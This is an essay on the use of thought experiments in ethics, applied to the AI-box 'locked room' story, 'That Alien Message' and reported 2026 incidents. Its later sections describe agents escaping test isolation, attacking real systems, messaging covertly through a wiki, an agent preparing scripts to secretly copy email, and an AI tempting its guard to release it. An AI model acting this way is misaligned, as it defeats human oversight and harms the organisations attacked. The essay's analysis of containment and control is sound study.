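In *Imaginary Cases in Ethics*, Davis (2012) argues for caution with invented cases but does not reject them all. He distinguishes nine uses, including illustrating an idea, giving a counterexample and working out what someone is committed to. He finds some uses more or less unobjectionable, but he thinks others call for special care or should be avoided. He is particularly worried about imaginary cases used to defend torture.

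Makoto Suzuki, who commented on the article in the same journal, welcomes the caution but thinks Davis goes too far. Suzuki mainly argues that judgements about unrealistic cases can be credible because people can sometimes know what would happen in them. For example, if a punch did no more to a human body than a snowflake does, most of what is now wrong with punching people would disappear. The premise is biologically absurd, but readers need no special training to judge the case, and they learn from it that the wrongness depends largely on the harm. So the argument from reliability can't justify a general ban, though it remains a reason for doubt where readers can't tell what would happen or can't set aside an ordinary habit of judgement.

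Suzuki also thinks people often need imaginary cases to test a principle or choose between rival theories. In a passage Klampfer quotes, Jeff McMahan says he would test whether a person's intention affects the permissibility of an act by inventing two cases with the same movements and consequences, in which one person intends the harm and the other only foresees it. Two historical events would differ in many other ways, and readers would be influenced by what they already thought of the people involved. This is a good defence of invented cases, but McMahan's pair could be realistic. Unrealistic cases are indispensable only when no realistic case distinguishes the features or theories in question. That does happen, but two theories that agree about every realistic case will also give the same advice in practice.

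Suzuki's reply doesn't defeat the argument from missing detail, because Suzuki claims only that people can know what would happen in some unrealistic cases. The punch that feels like a snowflake leaves readers little to fill in, whereas the people-seeds leave them a good deal. Authors can often add the missing detail, so the argument is a reason to do that before drawing conclusions from a story. It doesn't show that the story must be realistic. Even Wilkes would let a physicist imagine a human being travelling at the speed of light, though she wouldn't let someone use the same case to study what human beings can survive. This is close to Dowding's view that imaginary cases should be assessed by their role in an argument.

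Suzuki and Dancy disagree most clearly about arguing from a merely possible case to an actual problem, which Suzuki counts among the proper uses of imaginary cases. Dancy seems to be right here, at least when the story is the only evidence. In the ticking-bomb story, torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb in time. A reader may agree that torture would be permissible there without knowing whether a real government should allow it. *On Thought Experiments* points out that the answer depends on how often people tell the truth under torture, and on how often the police hold the right person while a bomb is about to go off. Stoner and Swartwood defend fanciful examples in general and accept the ticking bomb as a counterexample to an absolute ban on torture, but they call it a "gross abuse" to argue from it to real policy.

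Suzuki's defence of moral judgements doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which was to forecasts. Yudkowsky's and Dancy's objections both apply to anyone who uses the locked-room story to argue that laboratories should keep advanced AI sealed. Anyone making that argument would need evidence from outside the story about how likely a real AI is to deceive its guards, and about what else the guards could do to detect deception.

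## The case for judging a premise by its role in the argument

Conceivabilists accept any coherent premise, and realists about cases accept only plausible ones, so both could judge a premise without knowing what argument it supports. On a third view, readers have to know the argument first, because the same premise can be harmless in one argument and ruin another. Walsh (2020) defends this view in *The Non-Identity Problem and the Admissibility of Outlandish Thought Experiments*, using a puzzle about birth.

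### Kangaroos and artificial wombs

The puzzle comes from Parfit. A fourteen-year-old girl has a child and, because she is so young, gives him a bad start in life, though his life is still worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm. So the boy can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, since he would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Parfit concluded that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone.

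Kangaroos can pause an embryo's development during lean periods and resume the pregnancy when conditions improve. Walsh points out that if humans could do this, the girl could conceive at fourteen and give birth to the same boy at eighteen. People would then be much more willing to say that she harmed him by having him at fourteen. So Parfit's puzzle arises only if everyone agrees to leave out kangaroo cases, which is odd in a field where impossible cases are common and Parfit himself defended them.

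Walsh considers a general rule against comparing an act with alternatives that are impossible under the laws of nature or in the present circumstances. He rejects it because it would also threaten many useful thought experiments. His own rule applies only to actionable harm, where the question is whether to hold somebody responsible. Nobody can reasonably expect a girl to pause her pregnancy, so the fact that a kangaroo could have done so doesn't count against her. Walsh does count it against a drunk driver that he could easily have killed someone, even if he gets home without hitting anyone.

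His other main example is about who should decide whether a pregnancy continues. A man called Jim denies that the pregnant woman should have more say than the father. He imagines a world in which foetuses grow in incubators, where there would be no reason to give her more say. This shows that the woman's stronger claim doesn't hold in every possible world, but it shows nothing about couples now, because in our world the woman is pregnant. What people owe one another often depends on facts like this, so we could be right that she should have more say in our world and also right that she shouldn't in Jim's.

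Walsh also imagines a debate about imprisonment without trial in which someone brings up hypothetical people who enjoy being locked up. Such people are irrelevant to what a government may do to its actual prisoners, but they could matter to a general moral principle. In the locked-room story, the claim about captivity is a general principle about thinking beings, so an AI that liked its room would be a fair case to raise. The principle would probably have to be limited to thinking beings locked up against their will.

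Walsh is less convincing about the philosopher Michael Tooley, who imagines a chemical that makes a kitten grow into a cat with the mental abilities of an adult human. Tooley argues that killing a foetus is no more seriously wrong than killing a kitten that could have been injected with the chemical, and uses this against the view that a foetus's potential to become a person makes killing it wrong. Walsh replies that the chemical doesn't exist, and that killing kittens and killing foetuses aren't equivalent in our world. But Tooley is arguing against a general principle about potential persons, and Walsh accepts that strange cases can be used against general principles. A better reply might be that a kitten that needs an injection has less potential than a foetus that is already growing.

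Walsh admits that it can be hard to know what is impossible in present circumstances. If drinking the right mixture of iodine and calcium could delay a birth by ten years, people would judge the girl differently depending on whether anyone knew this. New technology can also make a previously impossible alternative available, so a premise that was irrelevant to blame in one decade may be relevant in the next.

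He would allow outlandish cases by default, until someone shows that they are irrelevant to the debate. That seems right for arguments about principles, where a bad counterexample does little harm while people look for its flaw. But it is too lenient when someone wants a laboratory to act on a thought experiment. Anyone who makes a practical recommendation should have to show that the strange premises don't affect it.

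### What each use of a story requires

Walsh describes three functions of thought experiments, without claiming that there are no others:

- A *counterexample* attacks a universal claim. For example, a harmless white lie counts against the claim that lying is always wrong.
- An *intuition pump* leads readers from their reaction to one case towards a general conclusion. The trolley problem, for example, leads many people to conclude that the number of lives saved matters.
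- A *clarifying device* separates commitments that people tend to confuse. In Plato's *Republic*, a magic ring makes its wearer invisible, so he can commit crimes without getting caught. Someone who would behave justly only without the ring was being prudent.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump." In *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, he compares intuition pumps to Aesop's fables and calls them "persuasion machines." A reader who feels persuaded by one still has to find out whether its conclusion is true.

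Dowding distinguishes five uses, which overlap with Walsh's three, and thinks the importance of internal and external validity varies between them.

Premises that only illustrate a claim need the least plausibility. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagines a man whose legs are paralysed and who feels great pain when he moves his arms. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if his overall welfare were as high as other people's, and pain relief even though he has full use of his arms. Cohen uses the example to illustrate the claim that egalitarians care about both resources and welfare. If a reader finds the combination unlikely, Cohen could use two patients instead, one with each condition.

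An analogy works only if we can trust our verdict on the story and the story closely matches its target. In another of Thomson's stories about abortion, you wake up connected to a famous violinist with fatal kidney disease. Music lovers have kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and he will die if you disconnect him within nine months. Thomson thinks you may disconnect him, so a foetus's right to life wouldn't by itself show that abortion is wrong. Because you were kidnapped, the story matches pregnancy after rape better than pregnancy after consensual sex, for which Thomson invents other cases.

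A comparison between cases can be useful even when people disagree somewhat about the individual cases. The philosopher Philippa Foot compared the driver in the trolley problem with a judge who can prevent a deadly riot by having an innocent man executed. Both would kill one person to save several, but she thought only the driver would be justified, and wanted to know why. Dowding reports that in Joshua Greene's experiments about four in five people approved of a bystander diverting the trolley, while fewer than a third approved of saving the five in the comparison cases. That difference needs an explanation even if some of the verdicts are wrong. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still gives the right difference between two suitcases, provided the error is the same both times. External validity can still be a problem, because a fine distinction that matters between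 two tidy cases may make no difference in a messier one.

A test of a theory needs strong internal validity because so much depends on the verdict. Bernard Williams imagines that a captain will kill twenty local people unless Jim, a visitor, kills one of them. Williams thinks utilitarianism makes the right choice obvious and leaves Jim nothing to regret, and he objects to both implications. Dowding says such a case could refute a moral theory if moral theories are like mathematical theorems, but he thinks no single case is decisive if they are more like scientific theories. This weakens the argument that one clear counterexample is enough to refute a universal moral principle, though such a counterexample would still be a strong reason to doubt the principle.

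Theories can also be used to challenge verdicts. Suppose a rescuer in a storm can save either one person on a rock or five people in a boat. Most people would save the five. Dowding suggests that a committed egalitarian should roll a die to equalise everyone's chances, saving the person on the rock if it lands on one and the five otherwise. But this gives the person on the rock one chance in six and each of the others five in six, whereas a coin toss would give everyone an equal chance. So a case can also fail because its author is mistaken about what happens in it.

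The fifth use is as a structural model, where the pattern of outcomes matters more than the story. In a case by the philosopher David Estlund, Dr Slice can operate on a patient and Dr Patch can sew her up afterwards. She will live only if both act. If Slice operates alone, she will die, and if Patch sews without an operation, she will suffer for nothing. Dowding gives the outcome a value of α if both act, 0 if neither acts and β if only one acts, where α is much greater than 0 and β is less than 0.

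If Patch will sew, Slice should operate, because α is better than β. If Patch won't, Slice should stay away, because 0 is better than β. The same holds for Patch. So if neither turns up, each can truthfully say that acting alone would have made things worse, although together they could have saved her. This reasoning is deductive, so it doesn't depend on how readers react to the doctors, but it leaves open whether a real situation has the same structure.

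In a 2016 article on validity in thought experiments, the philosopher James Wilson treats external validity as the harder and more important problem. Furman quotes his description of ethical thought experiments as toy cases that simplify a problem to make it tractable. For Wilson, a rigorous case needs both internal and external validity, so a trustworthy verdict about the toy case isn't enough. An author can often improve internal validity by rewriting the story, for example by giving the woman in the locked room another way out. But whether the verdict carries over to a laboratory depends on facts about the laboratory, which rewriting the story can't change.

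Peter Singer's story of a child drowning in a shallow pond shows the difficulty. Nearly everyone agrees that a passer-by should rescue the child, even at the expense of muddy clothes, and Singer argues that people similarly have a duty to help the world's poor. Dowding objects that someone who found a child drowning there every day might do better to persuade others to help build a fence. Agreeing that the passer-by should rescue one child doesn't settle whether people should give aid or work for structural change. Singer spent much of his article arguing that certain differences between the cases, such as distance, don't matter.

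Wilson's emphasis on external validity suits thought experiments that serve as analogies or support practical recommendations better than those meant to clarify what someone thinks. Plato's ring can help someone find out whether they value justice for its own sake, even if no real situation resembles it.

### The lessons of the locked room

A premise is essential if changing it would change the lesson. The locked-room story is used differently for each of its three lessons, so each lesson has different essential premises.

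| Lesson | Use of the story | Isolation | Communication only by talk | One person controls access | Visitor from the present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can safely judge a more capable mind by talking to it | Intuition pump for a general factual claim | Essential: she can't check what the AI tells her | Essential: she has no other evidence | Not essential | Essential: an expert might ask better questions |
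| It is wrong to keep a thinking being locked up | Illustration of a moral principle | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential | Not essential |
| People should keep advanced AI sealed | Analogy with decisions in real laboratories | Essential: the seal has to work | Essential: engineers may have other evidence | Essential: colleagues could share or delay the decision | Essential: engineers know the history of their field |

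The claim about captivity doesn't depend on any of the four assumptions. If the AI could telephone its friends and a committee held the key, keeping it locked up would be just as wrong, if it was wrong at all. The version where freeing the AI might kill everyone outside serves as a counterexample to the principle. That counterexample depends on the danger, but not on the woman having slept for centuries.

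The recommendation to keep advanced AI sealed depends on all four premises, partly because it needs every premise that is essential to the claim about judging. The recommendation could still be right, and someone could defend it with evidence about real systems without mentioning the room.

### Changing one premise at a time

The third view implies a procedure for finding essential premises:

1. State the lesson in one sentence.
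2. List the premises, including any that readers have to supply themselves.
3. Change one premise and judge the new story afresh.
4. See whether the lesson still holds, fails or needs rewording, then restore the premise and try another.

In *The Logic of Inference of Thought Experiments in Political Theory*, Blau recommends changing variables one at a time, as in a controlled experiment. Dennett credits a similar idea to his co-author Douglas Hofstadter, who compared an intuition pump to a gadget and advised turning all its knobs.

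Suppose the story is meant to show that nobody can safely judge a more capable mind by talking to it. The woman could sleep for three centuries instead of five, or someone else could hold the key, and she still couldn't tell whether the AI means well. But an engineer from the AI's own time might judge it better than she does. The story therefore supports only the narrower but still useful lesson that someone who knows nothing about such minds can't safely judge them by talking to them.

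Changing a feature of a thought experiment can also reveal a premise that the author never mentioned. Dennett and Hofstadter varied several features of the Chinese room, including the size of the system and the speed of the man inside. To keep up a conversation, the man would have to race through an enormous rulebook, and readers who picture this may be less sure that nothing in the room understands Chinese. If so, their original verdict depended partly on the assumption that the man was slow.

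A story isn't necessarily bad because changing a premise changes the verdict. If the premise is relevant to the lesson, the verdict should depend on it. Dennett objects to stories that work only as long as readers don't think clearly about some part of the problem. He calls them "boom crutches" because they explode in the user's face.

Furman describes another way to misread a result. A scientist who wants to study matches without interference strikes one in a vacuum and concludes that matches have nothing to do with fire, but the vacuum has removed the oxygen a match needs to burn. Similarly, if an author removes all communication from the locked-room story and readers stop caring about the AI's captivity, the reason may be that they no longer know it wants to leave. The author could test this by having the AI scratch a request for release on the wall and seeing whether readers care again.

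Premises can also matter in combination, as with the colleague who helps only if the woman also has the AI's records. Blau therefore recommends looking for interaction effects. Keeping or changing each of the locked room's four assumptions gives only sixteen versions to test. Dowding adds that the order in which people read the variations can affect their judgement, even when different authors have published them over many years. Varying the order between readers would help to show whether it matters.

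### Stories that change their role

This approach assumes that readers can tell what a story is for, but this is often unclear. An author may use a story as an illustration in one paragraph and as evidence in the next. Dowding accepts that one case can have several uses and says that people often misuse standard examples by taking them out of context.

He gives an example from the history of ethics. Thomas Aquinas argued that an act with a good and a bad effect may be permissible if the person intends only the good one, and he used this doctrine to show that killing in self-defence can be justified. Later writers often use killing in self-defence to illustrate the doctrine. If they also treat such killing as evidence for the doctrine, they are arguing in a circle, because Aquinas used the doctrine to justify the killing.

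People also use the ticking-bomb story in two roles, to test an absolute ban on torture and to support real policies. Furman objects even to the first use, on the grounds that false answers under torture are so common that they should be part of what we understand torture to be. In August 1945, for example, a captured American pilot falsely told his Japanese interrogators, after rough treatment, that the United States would drop atomic bombs on Kyoto and Tokyo.

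That claim seems too strong. Interrogators who torture a prisoner into telling the truth have still tortured him, so someone who says torture is always wrong has to say what they think of that case.

When an author hasn't made a story's role clear, readers can check whether the argument still works without it. If it does, the story was an illustration and its strangeness does little harm. If a step loses its support, the story was serving as evidence. Suppose an author uses the locked room to explain how an AI that means harm could say the same reassuring things as one that means well. Readers could follow that point without the room. Later, the author writes that laboratories should keep advanced AI sealed because no guard can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. If the woman's failure is the only support for that claim, the author is now using the story as evidence.

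Readers still remember the story after it is deleted from the text, and a vivid one may keep persuading them even after its author has called it a mere illustration. Readers may also disagree about whether a step has lost its support. They can then assess the story separately for each role, and may find that it is a good counterexample but poor evidence for a policy. This takes more work than requiring every story to be realistic, but that rule would exclude Plato's ring and wouldn't stop an author from treating a realistic story as evidence.

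## What changes when the AI is not isolated

Two of the locked room's lessons, the claim about judging and the recommendation to keep advanced AI sealed, depend on the AI being isolated and having no contact except talk. Neither premise describes how people use AI today, though many once expected both to.

### How the premise aged

In 1993, Vinge used a story about confinement to argue that confinement would fail. Around 2010, people who doubted that advanced AI would be dangerous often replied that nobody would be foolish enough to give it much freedom. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares recall this debate in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The sceptics pictured a machine that had no physical or digital connection to the world and could act only through highly trained, suitably paranoid gatekeepers.

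The premise of a sealed AI came partly from sceptics, who predicted that AI would be kept isolated, and people who worried about AI accepted it for the sake of argument. In his role-play, which was part of the same debate, Yudkowsky assumed that the containment was secure and tested only whether the human guard would let the AI out.

Yudkowsky and Soares now call the idea that laboratories might keep advanced AI in a box "quaint." Developers train their systems on internet-connected computers, let them run code, and offer products that can read a customer's email, photos and calendar. An AI with this access is more useful and earns more money. They also think a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor.

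A story about a sealed AI is less outdated as a picture of safety tests than as a picture of AI in everyday use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that most of its tests of hacking ability have no internet connection. In October 2026, after finding Claude models exploiting flaws in real websites and getting around restrictions, the company limited live internet access across its internal evaluations until it could establish that its safeguards were reliable, as The Tribune reported in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

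### Why a useful AI has influence

Yudkowsky and Soares also have an argument against boxing that doesn't depend on what laboratories currently do. They say you could easily stop an AI from affecting the world by burying its computers in concrete and never letting anyone near them, but then it couldn't cure cancer or invent anything. People build advanced AI because they want it to have large effects, and whatever lets it have good effects can also let it have bad ones.

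Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that can talk only to a woman called Alice. Its developers hope it will give them miraculous new technology through her. Since the developers want something no human could have designed, Alice will have to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares say the AI can then act in the physical world through her, as if her arms and legs were its own.

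Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a perfectly loyal and careful Alice, whom nobody had deceived about her job, would still be carrying out the AI's plans. They complain that people often take their argument to be that a clever enough AI could manipulate any guard, which they think is probably true but is not their point.

The argument doesn't need the sealed room. Alice could be a company with ten thousand employees, or the AI could publish its designs for anyone to use, and people would still be acting on advice they couldn't check. The thought experiment uses the room because it is the case most favourable to the sceptic. If an AI whose only contact is Alice can do harm through her, so can an AI with more contacts. A realistic premise would make the conclusion easier to reach, so the false one doesn't weaken the argument.

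The argument does need the premise that people can't check the advice. Suppose Alice asks only for the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,051. The AI answers 83 and 97, and she checks by multiplying them. There is only one right answer, so the AI can't choose a harmful one that passes her check. Factoring a number hundreds of digits long can be extremely hard, but checking the factors is still easy, so an AI restricted to such questions could be quite useful with little scope to do harm through its answers.

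A new drug is different, because many molecules might pass every test Alice knows how to run, and the AI chooses which one she gets. Clinical trials catch many accidental harms, but a designer who knew what a trial measured could make a drug whose harm appeared only after the trial ended.

Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that developers want advanced AI mainly for things like the drug. They compare checking a superintelligence's invention to studying a machine built by aliens with a strong incentive to trick you. That is a good reason to doubt that a box would make the most ambitious uses safe. It doesn't show that every useful AI is dangerous, because the harm an AI can do through its answers depends on how much choice it has and how well people can check the result.

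The locked-room story also gives the woman no reason to want anything from the AI, so she loses nothing by keeping the door shut. This makes it easy to accept a premise of the recommendation to seal advanced AI, that keeping a safe AI locked up would do comparatively little harm. But if the AI could end a disease that kills a million people a year, keeping it silent would do great harm. And if the woman left by another exit and had a factory make a medicine from the AI's instructions, the AI would affect everyone who took the medicine, even though its own door stayed shut.

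### *That Alien Message*

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, puts humans in the position of the confined AI. It is still used for teaching. Arthur Frost adapted it for an animation in 2024, and Yudkowsky reviewed the new text.

The story takes place in a world where people are cleverer than we are and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to get brighter or dimmer, one star per second, so each change carries one bit of information. The changes stop after about a month and a half, having delivered 4,194,304 bits, or about half a megabyte. They start again ten years later.

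Scientists work out that each batch is one frame of a film from a universe with different physics. By the third frame they have a fairly good theory of how objects there move. Much later they conclude that their own universe is a simulation, run by the beings sending the film, and that these beings aren't very bright. The humans hide their intelligence, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, and gain the power to act in the aliens' world. From the aliens' first attempts at conversation to the end of the story, three days pass for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

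Yudkowsky's stated moral for *That Alien Message* is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. The story also suggests that a narrow channel won't confine a mind that is clever and fast enough. The summary in LessWrong's rerun of the story gives only the lesson about evidence and omits the escape.

The lesson about evidence depends on the shortage of data. Yudkowsky was answering people who say that a finite amount of data can support only a finite number of conclusions. He agrees that there is a limit, but compares it to the limit on a supernova's output, which is still far too great for a flame-retardant suit to protect you. A bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but a single frame of the aliens' film holds more than four million bits.

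He then claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that this is wrong or at least misleading. Three frames might reveal that objects exist in three dimensions and that their motion can change over time. Each further frame adds less information, and more thinking can't make up for measurements the camera didn't take.

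In Newton's theory, all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple roughly a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (Titotal's figure is about ten times smaller, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam would register either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder. To explain the fall by attraction, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times heavier than anything in the picture was pulling from out of view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground exerts a constant force, or that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

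Titotal also showed readers a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, asked them to think about how an AI could derive general relativity from the two, and later revealed that both images were computer-generated. The software that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

Part of this dispute is about what Yudkowsky meant. He said that general relativity might not be the AI's leading hypothesis, and listing a theory among many possibilities is much easier than having good reason to believe it. Titotal takes him to mean that the AI would consider the theory fairly likely. If he meant that, the criticism seems right, because the frames don't contain the evidence that would favour general relativity over simpler theories.

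The criticism applies less to the lesson about confinement. In the story, once the humans have internet access, they read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had, so they don't get out by pure deduction. Titotal also accepts that no real AI of human-level generality would be nearly as short of data as the one with the webcam. A system trained on a large library of human writing wouldn't have to work out human psychology from a silent film.

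Other critics object to the speed the story assumes. Half a billion years in three days means that the humans think about sixty billion times faster than the aliens, whereas Vinge's captives needed only a millionfold speedup. The critics say the story is therefore a bad guide to any AI that people are likely to build soon, which would have far less computing power than the story assumes. One of them adds that more thinking time doesn't always help, since ten thousand geniuses with a billion years to think couldn't work out how many fingers a stranger is holding up behind his back.

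The premise of scarce data therefore makes escape harder than it would be for a real AI, while the premise of extreme speed makes it easier. Nobody can say how far these errors cancel out, so readers can't use the story to judge how likely a real AI would be to escape.

Defenders of the story can say that it is meant to show readers they have considered too narrow a range of cases. Someone who feels sure that an AI couldn't get out, because people would watch it closely and could always switch it off, may have only one kind of AI in mind. The story suggests another, which works like a whole society of clever people with years to think between the guard's sentences. On this defence, considering that kind of AI makes readers more cautious until they have better evidence. A plan that seems to work is also weak evidence against the claim that escape is impossible, even if nobody has carried it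 out.

This is a fair defence of the story as a prompt, but it won't satisfy someone whose claim was only about AI that people could actually build. That person can reply that no laboratory will ever run a mind sixty billion times faster than its guard. A more realistic version, which corrects both the speed and the isolation, still gives some reason for caution. If the humans thought only a thousand times faster than the aliens, three alien days would give them about eight years. In that time they would probably get nowhere with half a megabyte of film, but they might learn a great deal about the aliens from the aliens' entire library. We can infer less from this version about what the humans could do with that knowledge.

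In this world, the hardware melts whenever anyone tries to build a really powerful AI. This premise is strange, but it clearly makes no difference. Yudkowsky says it isn't important and that he needed it only to keep humans in the story for so long. He seems to be right, since without this premise the humans could have built an AI and left the escape to it.

### Walls that didn't hold

The isolation premise can mislead people by making containment look settled. The walls of the woman's room hold by stipulation, and readers who accept this go straight to asking whether she should open the door. In a laboratory, researchers have to test whether an AI's containment works.

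Isolation failed at OpenAI in July 2026, during a test of how well AI agents (AI systems that work through tasks by taking actions on a computer) could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt for the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI, the agents still had access to one internal service because they needed it to install software. The people running the test faced the same difficulty as Alice's employers, on a small scale, because the agents needed some contact with the outside world to do the work.

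Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been sealed. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, the company found three incidents in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. An outside partner had built the environments, and neither company had noticed that a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they mostly accepted this false premise, treating the real systems as part of the exercise.

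Anthropic says that none of the models deliberately tried to escape, and it considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' training. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the open connection is enough to explain how the models got out. Their behaviour afterwards is harder to excuse, since one model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same partner had built all four tests. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Google and Meta have also traced incidents of their own to misconfigured test environments.

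In another case, the testers deliberately gave the AI internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### Dangers other than persuasion

The isolation premise also makes persuasion look like the only danger. If nothing can leave the room unless the woman opens the door, the AI has to persuade her to open it. No one has reported that an AI talked a guard into letting it out in any of the 2026 incidents. *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the year's headlines about escaped AI into four kinds of event. One was a controlled study, and in the other three the weak point was in computer infrastructure. Training laboratory staff to resist persuasion would have done nothing about those weak points.

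An AI that can get out through an open connection doesn't need to persuade anyone, so we can learn very little from these incidents about what a more capable AI would do if every other route were closed. They don't show that persuasion is harmless. The locked-room story is still a reasonable way to think about an AI with no other way out, but engineers would first have to close the other routes.

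The AI in the story also has nobody to talk to except the woman. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents communicated with one another. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which agents doing web research used a little-known German wiki as a message board. Investigators found about 18,000 posts there. Someone who followed only the agents' conversations with people would have missed these exchanges.

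But an AI that acts in the world leaves evidence that the woman doesn't have. The investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' messages to one another, and Anthropic could search its records for signs that a model had reached the internet. Neither had to rely on asking an AI whether it meant well. This counts against applying the claim about judging to laboratories.

But the records helped only after the damage had been done. Until someone reads the record, an engineer who has a complete one is not much better placed than the woman. Hindustan Times, in *‘Significant loss of control’*, dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July and OpenAI's discovery of suspicious activity on its own systems to 19 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents took place in April, and it didn't find them until late July.

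It may be more useful to ask whether people can control an AI than whether it has escaped. In September 2026, a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which humans can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, Hindustan Times reports. That can happen even if the system was never confined. In November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts meant to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. What the agent was preparing to do would be just as worrying if nobody had ever tried to confine it.

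## What changes when one person does not control access

Even if engineers close every route out of the sealed room except the door, someone still has to decide whether to open it. In the locked-room story, one woman decides alone, and she has slept through the centuries in which people learned whatever they know about such machines. These two premises remove most of what a laboratory would rely on to make the same decision.

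### What a lone guard from the present lacks

The woman guarding the AI has no colleagues. A colleague could read the conversation the next morning, without having sat in the room while the AI pleaded, or could refuse to help open the door. How much colleagues help depends on how many guards must agree to open the door and whether they decide independently. Suppose the AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one guard. If the door needs keys from two guards who decide independently, the AI's chance falls to 9 per cent. If whatever persuades one guard always persuades the other, it stays at 30 per cent. If five independent guards each hold a key that opens the door on its own, the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

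Requiring both guards to agree also makes them more likely to turn down a trustworthy AI. If each guard has an independent 80 per cent chance of recognising that the AI is trustworthy, both will recognise it only 64 per cent of the time.

Because the woman comes from the present, she can't check what the AI tells her about the years she missed. It might say that people have freed hundreds of machines like it without trouble. Someone who had lived through those years would know whether this was true, and might also know which tests had exposed dishonest machines. The woman has no basis for even a rough estimate of how likely an AI is to be trustworthy.

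The woman with the key also faces an all-or-nothing choice. A laboratory could give the AI supervised work for a month, withdraw the AI if anything went wrong, and use the results to decide about the next month. An AI with a limited job has some opportunity to do harm, so its good behaviour is better evidence that it can be trusted than ten blameless years alone in a sealed room. The story doesn't strictly rule out a trial period, but readers probably assume there can't be one, because one woman couldn't supervise the AI's work or bring it back.

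### Who volunteers to be the guard

An online essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, questions the choice of guards in role-plays like Yudkowsky's. The writer estimates that the person playing the AI talks their way out within a few hours about half the time, and finds this surprising because a guard can win by just saying no. The writer doubts that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, could persuade a guard to release him that quickly. Prison guards rarely let anyone go, even prisoners more intelligent than they are.

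The writer concludes that the people playing the guards were weak opponents because they had thought a lot about strange AI scenarios and were unusually willing to change their minds when given an argument. In Tolkien's novel, the Ring tempts each person with something suited to them, and the wisest characters doubt that they could resist it for long. Hobbits, who have simple moral views and modest desires, do better. The writer would therefore prefer guards who sincerely hold a simple morality and don't reflect on it much, or people trained to resist new arguments, such as prison guards or spies.

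One commenter thought the comparison with prisons was misleading because most prisoners have little to offer or threaten, a guard who frees one will almost certainly be blamed, and the freed prisoner has to spend a lifetime in hiding. Another replied that someone who freed a real AI might also face arrest, which the role-play doesn't simulate. Its rules even let the person playing the AI invent the background, so if that player says the guard won't be arrested, the guard has to keep playing as though this were true.

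These are good reasons not to assume that real guards would give in at the rate seen in role-plays. But a laboratory might well choose guards who understand AI, and many such people probably resemble the volunteers. If so, the role-plays may be a fair guide to what would happen if laboratories did not follow the essay's advice.

A guard who can't be persuaded by any argument is ideal only if the door should always stay shut, because he will ignore good evidence that the AI is trustworthy along with the bad. A laboratory could have people who are good at weighing evidence decide in advance what would justify opening the door, and have a stubborn guard hold everyone to that decision. The woman in the locked room has to do both jobs during one conversation.

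### A story with a missing second guard

In Darnton's *The Oracle of Delphi, Indiana*, the absence of a second guard is part of the plot. The story won a first prize in a competition for young people and appears in *Youth and Peace in the Age of AI* (2024), a collection from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs.

In 2145, future versions of the United States and China jointly run an authority that keeps two superintelligent AIs cut off from the internet. The AIs answer questions, and the authority vets each answer before releasing it. Professor Long, the deputy director, is supposed to visit DELPHI, one of the AIs, only with the director, Admiral Song, who represents the other country. One day he comes alone and quietly locks the door. DELPHI asks where Song is, and he says she had to take a call.

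Long's wife is dying of a prion disease. DELPHI supplied a cure the year before, but the authority is vetting string theory equations first and won't reach the cure before she dies. Long begs for help. DELPHI says it can't break the rules, then mentions a USB port on the wall. Long leaves with a few megabytes of data on a drive. Once alone, DELPHI begins reciting prime numbers. Calculating primes was its original goal, which it claimed to have given up, so readers will suspect that the drive contains more than a cure.

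DELPHI can tempt Long without a brilliant argument because he wants something that only DELPHI can give him in time. Tolkien's hobbit Sam is harder to tempt because he wants only a small garden, which he can have without the Ring. Choosing a steady guard is not enough, because his circumstances can change after he takes the job. The slow vetting that makes DELPHI's answers safer to use also drives Long to go in alone.

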